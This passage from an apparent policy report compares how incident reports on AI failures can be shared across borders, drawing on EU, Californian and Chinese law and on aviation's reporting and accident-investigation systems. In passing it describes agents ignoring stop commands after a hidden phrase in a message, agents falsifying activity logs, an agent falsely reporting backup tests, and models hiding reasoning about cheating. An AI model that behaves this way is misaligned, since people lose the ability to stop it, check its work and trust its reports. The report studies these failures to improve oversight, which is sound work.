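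The delay is dangerous if other copies are still running. If 20 more companies elsewhere use the downloaded model for the same job, and their agents together injure one person every three days, there will be about five more injuries between hour 4 and day 15. Even then the reports go to regulators, and none of the four reporting duties requires a warning to those 20 companies. The developer could choose to publish a warning in the first hour. OpenAI published the Hugging Face case the day after making the connection.

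### What held the lessons back

Differences between countries explain fairly little of what went wrong in 2026. They do explain why OpenAI notified Brussels of the Hugging Face hack while California's law required no report, but California lost little because OpenAI had already published the main facts. The differences mattered more after publication, because the EU's AI Office can demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials in Sacramento or Canberra have no automatic right to see what the companies hand over. The news took nine days to move through the Australian government, but this had little to do with differences between countries. OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, and the rest of the time passed while Services Australia checked the flaw and the news moved up to other offices. OpenAI could also have written directly to the country's AI Safety Institute.

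Late detection did more harm. It accounts for 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case, about ten weeks in the police case and perhaps two months in Google's. Shorter reporting deadlines would not have reduced these delays, because the deadlines run only from discovery.

OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days in the Medicare case. In July it had told Hugging Face on the day it found the link. In August it waited until it had finished its internal investigation, and it has since apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI probably acted faster in July because Hugging Face was already investigating in public, whereas the Australians had noticed nothing. No change in the law explains the difference. Google also chose to stay silent, at least publicly, from late July to mid-September.

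Narrow thresholds left these decisions to the companies. None of the summer's early cases triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The EU's definition is uncertain enough that a company can defend not reporting. The warning signs of May and June also stayed inside OpenAI because of the thresholds. A duty to report near misses might have given someone outside the company a chance to see them.

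The lesson that spread fastest did so without a regulator's involvement. Hugging Face published on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July, and by 30 July Anthropic had searched its own records and published what it found. This took two weeks in total, while California allows 15 days for a single report. But this sharing worked because a victim noticed an attack and was willing to talk about it, whereas the Medicare portal's operators had noticed nothing.

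These conclusions rest on publicly known cases, all involving American developers. Chinese developers may have had fewer break-ins or publicly disclosed fewer. If the second explanation is right, differences between countries prevent more learning than the known cases suggest.

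## Legal limits on passing a report to another country

The European Commission holds documents that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it about the 2026 break-ins. If Australian officials asked for copies, the Commission would have to check the AI Act's confidentiality rules before answering. Officials in California and China face different limits. The EU and California rules restrict what an authority may do with a report, but the developer can still send its own account to anyone. In China, rules on data exports and software vulnerabilities restrict companies and researchers as well.

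### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in doing so. It protects trade secrets (including source code), inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The purpose, according to *Recital 167*, is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

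Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. They must follow any relevant international and trade agreements and first have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. With such an arrangement, Portugal could send Chile the full report on its hospital agent. But the paragraph covers only "regulatory authorities". Australia's AI Safety Institute may not count as one, and a public incident database doesn't.

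In an emergency, paragraph 4 is more useful. It preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The article doesn't specify whether this includes cooperation with countries outside the EU. That hardly matters for a public warning, because Chilean hospitals can read it too. In the warning, Portugal could name the product, describe the failure and tell hospitals which permission to switch off.

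Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. This protects patients and developers, but a Chilean regulator that notices a similar failure three years later may find the Portuguese logs already deleted.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 only appears to balance companies' secrets against regulators' needs, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Paragraph 5 of the article already allows similar access for foreign regulators, but each arrangement has to be negotiated first.

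### California's exemption from public records law

The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research website, exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. A Portuguese official therefore has no right under that Act to see a report, but the exemption does not forbid the state from disclosing one.

The law is less clear on whether California may volunteer a report to a foreign government. It lists the permitted recipients, all of them American, and doesn't mention foreign governments or rule them out. A cautious official would probably treat the list as complete. The federal government is on the list, and SB 53 sets no conditions on what it does with a report afterwards, so a Californian report could reach Lisbon through the federal government if federal secrecy rules allowed it.

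The annual summary that begins in 2027 is more likely to reach other countries. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also be anonymous, which is difficult when few companies train models above the law's computing threshold. If the summary mentioned an agent that injured a hospital patient in Lisbon, readers might work out which company made the agent. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore publish little more than the number of incidents.

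### State secrets and data exports in China

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers economic and technological matters as well as defence, and nobody may send classified material abroad without official approval. A foreign regulator can't tell whether officials have classified an incident file, though a report on a power grid failure seems more likely to be classified than one on a failure in a hospital's booking system. Under the Data Security Law, companies also need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

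Separate rules cover other exports of data. Some transfers need a security assessment by the national cyberspace authority, which can extend the result for three years, according to the text in CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights laws. This procedure suits a company that exports the same kind of data every day better than a hospital that urgently needs to send one set of logs. Companies that send personal information abroad have further duties, such as notifying the people concerned. A short summary of the failure, with the model version and the number of patients affected, would avoid most of these rules if it contained no personal, classified or otherwise restricted data.

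### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

Since September 2021, the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have controlled what people in China may do with a vulnerability, a flaw in hardware or software that an attacker can exploit. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among the country's main cybersecurity rules. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reproduces the full text in translation.

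A company that provides a product must immediately tell the maker of any faulty component. Within two days, it must also report to the industry ministry the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and the harm the flaw could do. It must then repair the flaw and tell affected users how to protect themselves. The ministry's platform passes each report to the police ministry's notification centre and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team.

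People and organisations that look for vulnerabilities also may not publish a flaw before a repair is available unless the authorities agree, and they may not publish tools for exploiting it. Article 9(7) bars them from giving undisclosed information about a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals "other than network product providers".

That last exception is easy to miss, and *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, an analysis by the American security firm Recorded Future, omits it, describing the rules as a ban on disclosure to foreign entities. If a researcher in Chengdu finds that a hidden command in an email makes a Californian company's agent delete records, the researcher may tell the company but may not warn the Portuguese hospital or the EU's AI Office until the flaw is public.

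The rules cover only some AI failures. One of the ministry's databases accepts reports about AI products, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing launches websites reporting cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. A hidden command that hijacks an agent fits the usual meaning of a vulnerability well. If an agent falsely reports that it tested a hospital's backups, an attacker may have nothing to exploit, so the rules arguably don't apply. The rules also set no minimum severity and don't explain how they apply to multinational companies with offices in China. Scott and colleagues suspect that the vagueness is deliberate because it lets officials enforce the rules when convenient. When it's unclear whether the rules cover an incident, a company's lawyers will probably advise it not to disclose anything abroad.

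The only known case of possible enforcement followed a report that the rules allowed. In November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software, to the American foundation that maintains it. A month later, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a contract. The US Cyber Safety Review Board worried that the punishment would deter other researchers from reporting flaws responsibly, according to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*.

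### Whether fewer warnings now leave China

Scott and colleagues looked for a deterrent effect in about 24,000 vulnerability records from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5. They examined how often these companies credited Chinese organisations before and after July 2020, when a draft law first signalled the reporting duty; July 2021, when the rules came out; and September 2021, when they took effect.

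Apple's and VMware's records showed no significant change at any of these dates, and F5's contained no credits to Chinese organisations. Red Hat's showed a fall in 2017, long before the rules. At Microsoft, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low, averaging 61% below the level a statistical model predicted.

Nearly all of the drop in Chinese reports to Microsoft came from one company, Qihoo 360. It supplied 691 of the 1,090 Chinese reports before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. The US Department of Commerce had put Qihoo 360 on a trade restriction list on 5 June 2020. The American sanction therefore seems to have cut off more reports than the Chinese rules did in their first year, though some reports may have continued without credit, since unattributed ones rose at the same time. The title of SC Magazine's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not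 deterred by China’s vulnerability law* overstates the evidence, because the study ended within a year of the rules taking effect and flaws can take months to appear in public records.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a later Atlantic Council study, found more signs of harm in a public database run by CNCERT. The database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. The ministry must share its reports with CNCERT, so the flaws should have appeared in the database once manufacturers had repaired them. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not telling manufacturers about the flaws.

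An unnamed foreign company said that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but received no reports about them in return, while reports from China fell sharply. One company's account is weak evidence, but if its experience is typical, foreign manufacturers are losing warnings that Article 9(7) still allows.

According to the study, reports could next go to CNCERT's partners, which include a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this arrangement to making American companies report flaws to the cybersecurity agency CISA and then inviting the CIA and the NSA to be partners in its database.

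The agencies have access to the reports, but the evidence on whether they use them for attacks is ambiguous. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2022 Microsoft report that called the rules a likely reason Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws. Recorded Future counted twelve such uses in 2023 and only five in 2024, and suggests that China may be saving flaws for a crisis. If both a rise and a fall count as signs of weaponisation, attack figures can't show whether the agencies use the reports this way.

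Cary and Del Rosso also give the best argument for the Chinese system. If security firms in China can read every report, they can learn to detect attacks before a fix exists, whereas American firms often have to wait for publication or for an attack on a customer. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese firms have this access.

China publishes some warnings that foreign readers can get without an exchange agreement, but Chinese officials choose which ones. In April 2026, for example, a national vulnerability database issued a bulletin about a surge in AI-related flaws over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026).

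### Barriers that no secrecy clause creates

Even where the law lets an authority share a report, the developer may object that foreign competitors would learn its trade secrets. This objection is reasonable for training methods, system instructions and unpublished test results. It is much less convincing for a statement such as "an agent with permission to change medication schedules ignored a command to stop", because the customer saw it happen.

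Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove, because Portugal's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind an American court. An authority can take names and opinions about fault out of a report and still describe what the agent did. But if only three companies sell such agents to hospitals, a lawyer may still be able to work out which one was involved.

Logs can contain patients' names, diagnoses and messages from staff. EU data protection law restricts sending personal data outside the EU but does not cover anonymous information. Deleting names may not be enough to make a log anonymous, since a rare disease and a date can identify someone in a small town. A sequence of actions with no personal details, such as "read message, changed dose, received stop command, continued", could usually be sent outside the EU.

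Some details in a report would help an attacker repeat the failure. In an AI accident with no attacker, the exact phrase that made an agent ignore a command may be known only to the hospital and the developer, and it may also work on other companies' models. Scott and colleagues argue that reports of ordinary cyberattacks carry little of this risk because the attackers already know the flaw, but that argument doesn't cover such accidents.

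Security researchers deal with this problem by delaying publication. Google normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to make a repair before publishing details of the flaw, or seven days if attackers are already using it. A delay works less well for AI models that people have downloaded, because many copies may never receive the repair.

Authorities could also share a hash, a short code computed from a piece of text. Other hospitals could use it to search their logs for the same phrase, which the warning would not reveal. But a hash matches only exact copies, and an attacker who guesses the phrase can use the hash to check the guess.

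### One report after redaction

The following example is analysis and does not record any authority's decision. Suppose a phrase in a pharmacy's automatic message makes a hospital's AI agent treat stop commands as outdated. The agent gives a double dose to a patient, who is injured but survives. Authorities in Portugal, California and China each hold the same ten-part report, and a Chilean health regulator wants to read it.

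If Chile has no confidentiality arrangement with Portugal or the EU, Portugal issues a public warning. California publishes only its annual summary. China treats the phrase as a vulnerability and publishes a warning once the developer has a fix.

| Part of the report | Portugal | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | Yes | Year only | Unlikely |
| Product and model version | Yes | No | Yes |
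| Type of failure | Yes | Broad category at most | Yes |
| Harm to the patient | In general terms | As part of a count | Unlikely |
| Permissions the agent had | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Safeguard that failed | In general terms | No | In general terms |
| Exact phrase that caused the failure | No | No | No |
| Full activity log | No | No | No |
| Root cause, including training details and managers' decisions | No | No | No |
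| Repair or workaround | Yes | No | Yes |

The Chilean regulator could learn from Portugal's warning which product to look for and which permission to switch off. It could not tell whether a rival product has the same fault, because the warning leaves out the phrase and the root cause. California's summary would show that an AI model had injured somebody that year, which doesn't help a hospital decide what to do. Chilean hospitals could learn from China's warning which version to repair, but it would arrive only after the repair existed. If it didn't mention the injury, a busy hospital might leave the update until next month.

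Portugal could also send the phrase and the root cause under a confidentiality arrangement, and the Chilean regulator could test other agents with them. Sending the log would still have to comply with data protection law. The developer could send everything except the patient's data without waiting for any of the three authorities, but it would risk a lawsuit.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

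The best argument for secrecy, familiar from healthcare and aviation, is that people report more frankly when they don't fear legal consequences. If a developer expects Portugal to pass its report to Chile, and expects the report to reach an American court from there, it may tell the Portuguese authorities less too.

That argument works only if the authority asks for frank information. California keeps reports out of public view but doesn't ask developers for the cause, so it may get little candour in return. China asks about the cause but also about who was to blame. The EU gets more in exchange for its secrecy, at least from signatories of the Code of Practice, who must send a root cause analysis. Article 78 also leaves authorities room to warn others but doesn't require them to.

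There is a strong case for keeping patients' data, employees' names and the exact phrase that caused the failure secret, but a weak one for withholding the type of failure, the permission involved and the workaround. Publishing these last three may embarrass the developer and point lawyers to a possible claim, but a hospital running the same agent needs them immediately. The root cause is the hardest part to decide on, because engineers elsewhere need it and developers have the most reason to hide it. Authorities could keep it confidential until a repair is available or a fixed period has passed, then publish the technical explanation without the managers' decisions.

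## Aviation: protected reports and joint accident investigations

The aviation industry learns from failures through two separate systems. Confidential reporting schemes collect accounts of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. Official investigators examine accidents, and an international treaty gives several countries the right to take part. The reporting schemes depend on trust, because the only witness to a near miss is often the person who made the mistake. Investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and legal powers, so they rely less on people volunteering information.

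Aviation's vocabulary differs slightly from AI's. An "accident" involves a death or substantial damage, while an "incident" only raises the risk of an accident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out in time and an accident if it burns them.

### The American reporting system

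In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the scheme to NASA, which cannot punish them. The scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which Wei and Heim describe as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They add that regulators sometimes have a reason not to invite reports, because a long list of hazards can make them look bad.

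A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what happened, with contact details on a separate strip.
2. Analysts read the account and may phone the reporter to ask for more detail.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes names, airlines and exact dates from the account.
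4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert to somebody who can deal with it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter discusses some of them.

ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has sent several thousand alerts since it began. An alert has no legal force, so an airport that receives one about a confusing runway sign can ignore it. Anyone, including an airline in Chile, can search the database without signing a confidentiality agreement or asking the American government.

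### What the safe harbour covers

Two protections encourage people to report. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence against the person who sent it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers in some other way, if the person can show that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
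- the FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Suppose a pilot taxis onto a runway without permission and reports it to NASA that week. The control tower also recorded the mistake, so the FAA opens a case. The FAA may still put the violation on the pilot's record. But if the pilot shows the stamped strip from NASA as proof of the report, the FAA will not impose a fine or a licence suspension that could otherwise ground the pilot for weeks.

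The safe harbour therefore covers, roughly, only events that cause no serious harm. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. A similar rule for AI would protect a tester who reported that a hospital's agent had ignored a command to stop during a trial, but once the agent had injured a patient, the rule would no longer protect anyone and an investigation would take over.

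Of the two American protections, the waiver binds only the FAA, so a French prosecutor could ignore it. Removing the reporter's identity works in any country, because neither NASA nor the prosecutor then has a name to use. Promises of confidentiality in AI law do not offer the same protection across borders.

### The European version

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, instead makes many reports compulsory and sends most of them through the reporter's employer.

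| | ASRS | Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Compulsory for listed events, voluntary for others |
| Receiver | NASA | Usually the employer, then the national authority |
| Time limit | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation |
| Names | NASA removes them | National databases may not contain them |
| Protection | No fine or licence suspension | No proceedings over unintentional breaches known only from the report, and no retaliation by the employer |
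| Main exceptions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, incompetence, recent violations | Wilful misconduct, severe disregard of an obvious risk, national criminal law |
| Follow-up | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Where the organisation finds a safety risk, preliminary analysis within 30 days and final analysis normally within three months |

European countries pool their reports in a central repository, using a common format and risk scale. Outsiders have to apply for access, so the reports are less useful to a Chilean airline than those in NASA's database. But a European employer must analyse a reported event and follow up on any risk it finds, whereas an American pilot's report to NASA creates no such duty.

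Staff need protection from their employer because the employer often receives the report first. Under the regulation's principle of "just culture", staff should not suffer for honest mistakes that are in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence remains punishable. Prosecutors and courts still apply national criminal law, so the same report may put a pilot at greater legal risk in one member state than in another.

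Pooled reports can also lose detail when they are processed, a problem that AI incident databases will share. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is developing AI tools to help national authorities process reports. *AI for Safety Data Management*, an EASA presentation on the project, points out that people already alter the account of an event as it passes from the individual to the organisation and on to the authority. AI tools would probably be more consistent, but EASA asks whether they would smooth the data so much that important details disappear. If several countries used the same tool, they might all lose the same details.

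### What the reports can show

Good evidence shows that ASRS finds hazards. Studies cited by Wei and Heim conclude that the reports contain information unavailable elsewhere and that the FAA's voluntary programmes have helped the industry learn. It is much harder to say how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because airlines also adopted better engines, collision warnings, flight simulators and new crew training over the same fifty years. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) puts the worldwide record at one commercial airline accident per two million flights and credits the joint efforts of manufacturers, airlines and governments.

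The effect of the European regulation is just as hard to isolate. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) argued that the rate of fatal accidents had stopped falling while the number of flights would almost double by 2030. If the rate stayed constant, the number of fatal accidents would also about double. In its impact assessment, the Commission identified the problem as not being able to use feedback from experience well enough. That explains why the EU wanted more reports, but a later fall in accidents would not prove that the reports caused it.

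Voluntary reports can't measure the rate of accidents, or even of near misses. If pilots make 1,000 runway mistakes in a year and report 10% of them, NASA receives 100 reports. If they make only 500 mistakes the next year but report 30% of them after a publicity campaign, NASA receives 150 reports, a 50% increase even though mistakes fell by half. Dividing the reports by the number of flights would not help, because the share of mistakes that pilots report would still be unknown.

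A single report can still show that a hazard exists. One pilot's account of a misleading chart justifies checking the chart, no matter how many other pilots noticed the problem and didn't report it.

### Who investigates an accident

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating accidents. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation, a rule the European Union restates in Regulation 996/2010. That country may delegate the work to another country or ask for help. Annex 13 also gives rights to the countries connected with the aircraft. The right-hand column applies these roles to the Portuguese hospital's AI agent.

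| Country | Role under Annex 13 | Counterpart in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Leads the investigation | Portugal |
| State of registry | Leads if the accident cannot be placed in any country's territory; otherwise takes part | None, since nobody registers copies of a model |
| State of the operator | Takes part | Portugal, where the hospital is |
| State of design | Takes part | The United States, home of the developer |
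| State of manufacture | Takes part | Perhaps the country of a firm that turned the model into a hospital agent |

A country takes part through an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or airline. Representatives may examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. They must not disclose what they learn without the consent of the country leading the investigation. Countries whose citizens died have narrower rights, such as visiting the scene and receiving the final report.

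Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Police and courts can run their own inquiries alongside it. Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations. American law goes further by barring anyone from using a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the country's accident investigator, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims' lawyers can use many of the facts its staff collect. An airline can therefore discuss causes with the NTSB without the resulting report being used against it in such a lawsuit.

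The main deadlines are:

- 30 days for a preliminary report to the other countries involved;
- 60 days for those countries to comment on the draft final report, after which the leading country must either change the report or attach the comments if they ask it to;
- 12 months for a public final report, "if possible", and otherwise a public statement on every anniversary;
- 90 days for an authority to answer a safety recommendation addressed to it.

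The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that maintains the Annex, cannot fine a country for missing any of these deadlines, but the duty to answer recommendations creates a record. EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2025* (2025) covers the recommendations the agency received in 2024 and where they came from, so a foreign investigator can follow up on one. The EU's AI Act does not oblige an authority to answer a foreign recommendation about an AI model.

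### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The same aircraft had nearly crashed the previous evening. A different crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was driving and landed safely. According to Indonesia's final report, the crew's written account omitted the stall warning and the procedure that had saved them. Mechanics worked on the symptoms the crew had listed and returned the aircraft to service. A reported near miss can therefore fail to prevent a later accident if the report omits critical details.

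After the crash, information crossed borders quickly. Indonesia led the investigation, and the NTSB took part because a US company had designed and built the aircraft. On 7 November, nine days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency order about the fault that airlines worldwide could follow. Under ICAO's rules, a country that registers its first aircraft of a given type tells the state of design, which then knows where to send safety information. AI developers and governments have no comparable list of the hospitals that run a particular model.

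The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without the fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. All three acted before investigators had read the flight recorders, which went to France. The Chinese and European regulators acted because the two crashes looked similar. The FAA waited until satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site supported a link between them. After Boeing changed the software, the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, the EU in January 2021 and China in December 2021.

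Secrecy explains little of this, because the regulators had much the same information. They disagreed on how much evidence they needed before acting. The FAA also had to judge a design it had certified itself, after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing. An American agency judging a leading American AI model could face similar pressure, so other countries would need enough evidence to make their own decisions.

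Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, almost four years after the crash. The NTSB thought the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. It also complained that Ethiopia had not attached the NTSB's latest comments, so it published them itself. Readers in other countries could then compare both accounts, which they usually can't do when an AI developer disputes what its agent did.

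### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived into a mountain in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation and sent the flight recorders to Washington for analysis. The NTSB finished a report on the flight data in July 2022.

China published a preliminary report on time and short statements on the first two anniversaries of the crash, but no statement in 2025 or 2026. It said it had found no fault in the aircraft. The authorities have reportedly cited national security for withholding a final report (Insurance Journal, *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff*, 2026). Regan of CNN reported that China's aviation regulator had still not addressed the cause of the dive when the American data came out in May 2026.

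Flight data from the 2022 China plane crash show that someone moved both engines' fuel levers to "cutoff" at 29,000 feet. This was unlikely to be accidental, because a pilot has to pull the levers out before they will move. The control wheel then moved back and forth, which a former NTSB investigator interprets as a sign of a struggle, though *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle* stresses that this is not conclusive. The data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, but the cockpit voice recorder kept running on its battery. The NTSB did not release a transcript, because that decision belongs to China.

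The data became public because a Chinese citizen requested them under the US Freedom of Information Act. US law requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation when the final report appears or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. The two years ended in March 2024, but the citizen didn't make the request until January 2026. One country withheld the explanation, but part of it became public because another country had a copy and a legal limit on how long it could keep it secret.

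An AI agreement could include the same kind of time limit. The EU's AI Act sets no date for releasing a confidential report if the investigation stalls. But a fixed date could discourage countries from sharing evidence. If China had expected the release, it might have kept the recorders in Beijing.

According to the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, investigators have published final reports for only a little over half of the accidents from 2018 to 2023. Some missing reports are late rather than secret. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026) reported the day before the anniversary that analysis of the engines was still under way. In late July, an Indian minister told parliament that the report was not delayed and would be made public once the investigation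 ended, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026).

That investigation does show how the joint system works. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *Air India Crash* (2026) that specialists were examining the aircraft's thrust control module at the manufacturer's site in Seattle. India leads the investigation, but the people and equipment needed to test the module are in the United States. A Portuguese investigator examining a broken American AI agent would also need American help, but would have no treaty right to it.

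### Flight recorders and agent logs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that people investigating AI incidents would need activity logs, documents about the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs can include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request, because much of it is too sensitive for a public database.

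Their method borrows from aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. They sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The agent that gave a hospital patient a double dose did so because a phrase in a pharmacy's message made it treat stop commands as outdated. Its cognitive error was misjudging which instruction applied. The pharmacy's message was a contextual factor, and the hospital can block it today. A system factor might be training that taught the agent to trust outside messages too readily, which only the developer can change.

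Agent logs are weaker evidence than flight recorders in some ways. International standards require recorders on large airliners, and the crew can't edit the flight data. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents falsified parts of their activity records. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A chain of thought may therefore look innocent because of how the model was trained. Separate software that the agent cannot reach needs to write the logs, much as the voice recorder on flight 5735 had its own battery.

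AI investigators have one advantage, though. They can rerun the same model on the same inputs without the pharmacy's phrase and see whether the agent now obeys the command. Aviation investigators can use simulators, but they can't repeat the actual flight. The AI test works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model and its settings. The agent may also behave differently from run to run, so investigators would need to repeat the test many times.

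Even with full access, investigators may be unable to determine what caused an AI incident. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI could say only that the combination of several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, "may have played a part". Aviation investigators can often identify a component that contributed to an accident, such as the sensor in the Lion Air crash, but AI investigators may have to recommend a safeguard without knowing exactly why the model failed.

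### Independent investigators and the EU's AI Act

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts the NTSB's specialist teams with AI incident databases, which have no investigators and rely mainly on media reports. The closest AI equivalent to an NTSB investigation so far is a review at the developer's invitation, such as METR's 2026 examination of OpenAI's agents, where OpenAI decided which dates the review would cover. The NTSB sets its own scope and can demand evidence. Wei and Heim note that it also lets manufacturers and airlines take part, which gives them early access to safety information and a reason to cooperate. Because the NTSB has no power to regulate, it can criticise the aviation regulator, the FAA, as well as manufacturers such as Boeing.

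In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarises Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to bring two of these principles into the EU's AI Act: separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. Ansari adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or governments tend to politicise them.

Both changes would address weaknesses in the Act. Under Article 73, a provider reports to an authority that can order a recall, and then investigates its own product. An independent authority could take over the investigation after a death, interview the developer's engineers and publish the cause, while the regulator pursued any penalty separately. The EU has already passed such rules for aviation. But the authority could not investigate every AI incident and would have to choose those most likely to recur elsewhere.

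ASRS adds a protected channel for reporting near misses and leaves compulsory accident reports in place. The same division would suit AI better than protecting everyone who files a report from liability, because the prospect of penalties can deter carelessness, as it may have done with American data breaches.

### Whether AI is too different

Sceptics can point out that aviation has few manufacturers, a treaty and a shared commercial interest in safety. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, while an AI model can end up in thousands of products. Aviation accidents also happen in a well-defined setting, whereas Wei and Heim expect harms from general-purpose AI to involve many industries and far more organisations than the FAA's schemes do.

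This objection is weakest on the number of makers, because a fairly small group of companies trains the most powerful models. The state of design would usually be easy to identify when a developer runs its own agent as a service. It would be much harder to identify when a company in another country downloads a model, retrains it and sells the result. Investigators would then need help from both companies, and the original developer might know nothing about the new version.

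The lack of a treaty matters more. An airline needs permission to fly into another country, so every government has some leverage over foreign aircraft, but a developer can offer a model online before the local government has heard of it. Governments could still copy parts of the aviation system without a treaty, such as a confidential receiver for near misses, rules on keeping logs and time limits on secrecy. Portugal could also invite American experts to join an investigation, but it could not make them come or compel a Californian company to hand over its records.

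Aviation's commercial incentives may be the hardest part of its system to reproduce for AI. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline that flies the same aircraft, whereas an AI company may win customers when a rival's model fails. Anthropic did search its own records soon after OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, but that search followed bad publicity, and a near-miss scheme has to work before any bad publicity occurs.

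The American railways' copy of ASRS had a good legal design, but few companies joined it. An AI scheme might do better by recruiting individual engineers and testers, as ASRS recruits pilots, instead of waiting for companies. Wei and Heim point out that trade unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes and that the AI industry has almost no unions. Removing names would also protect AI staff less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots may fly the same route, but if only three people watched an agent ignore a stop command, their manager can guess who reported it. A ban on retaliation by employers, as in the European regulation, would protect those three people better than NASA's practice of returning the strip that identifies the reporter.

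## Medical devices: shared codes and alerts between regulators

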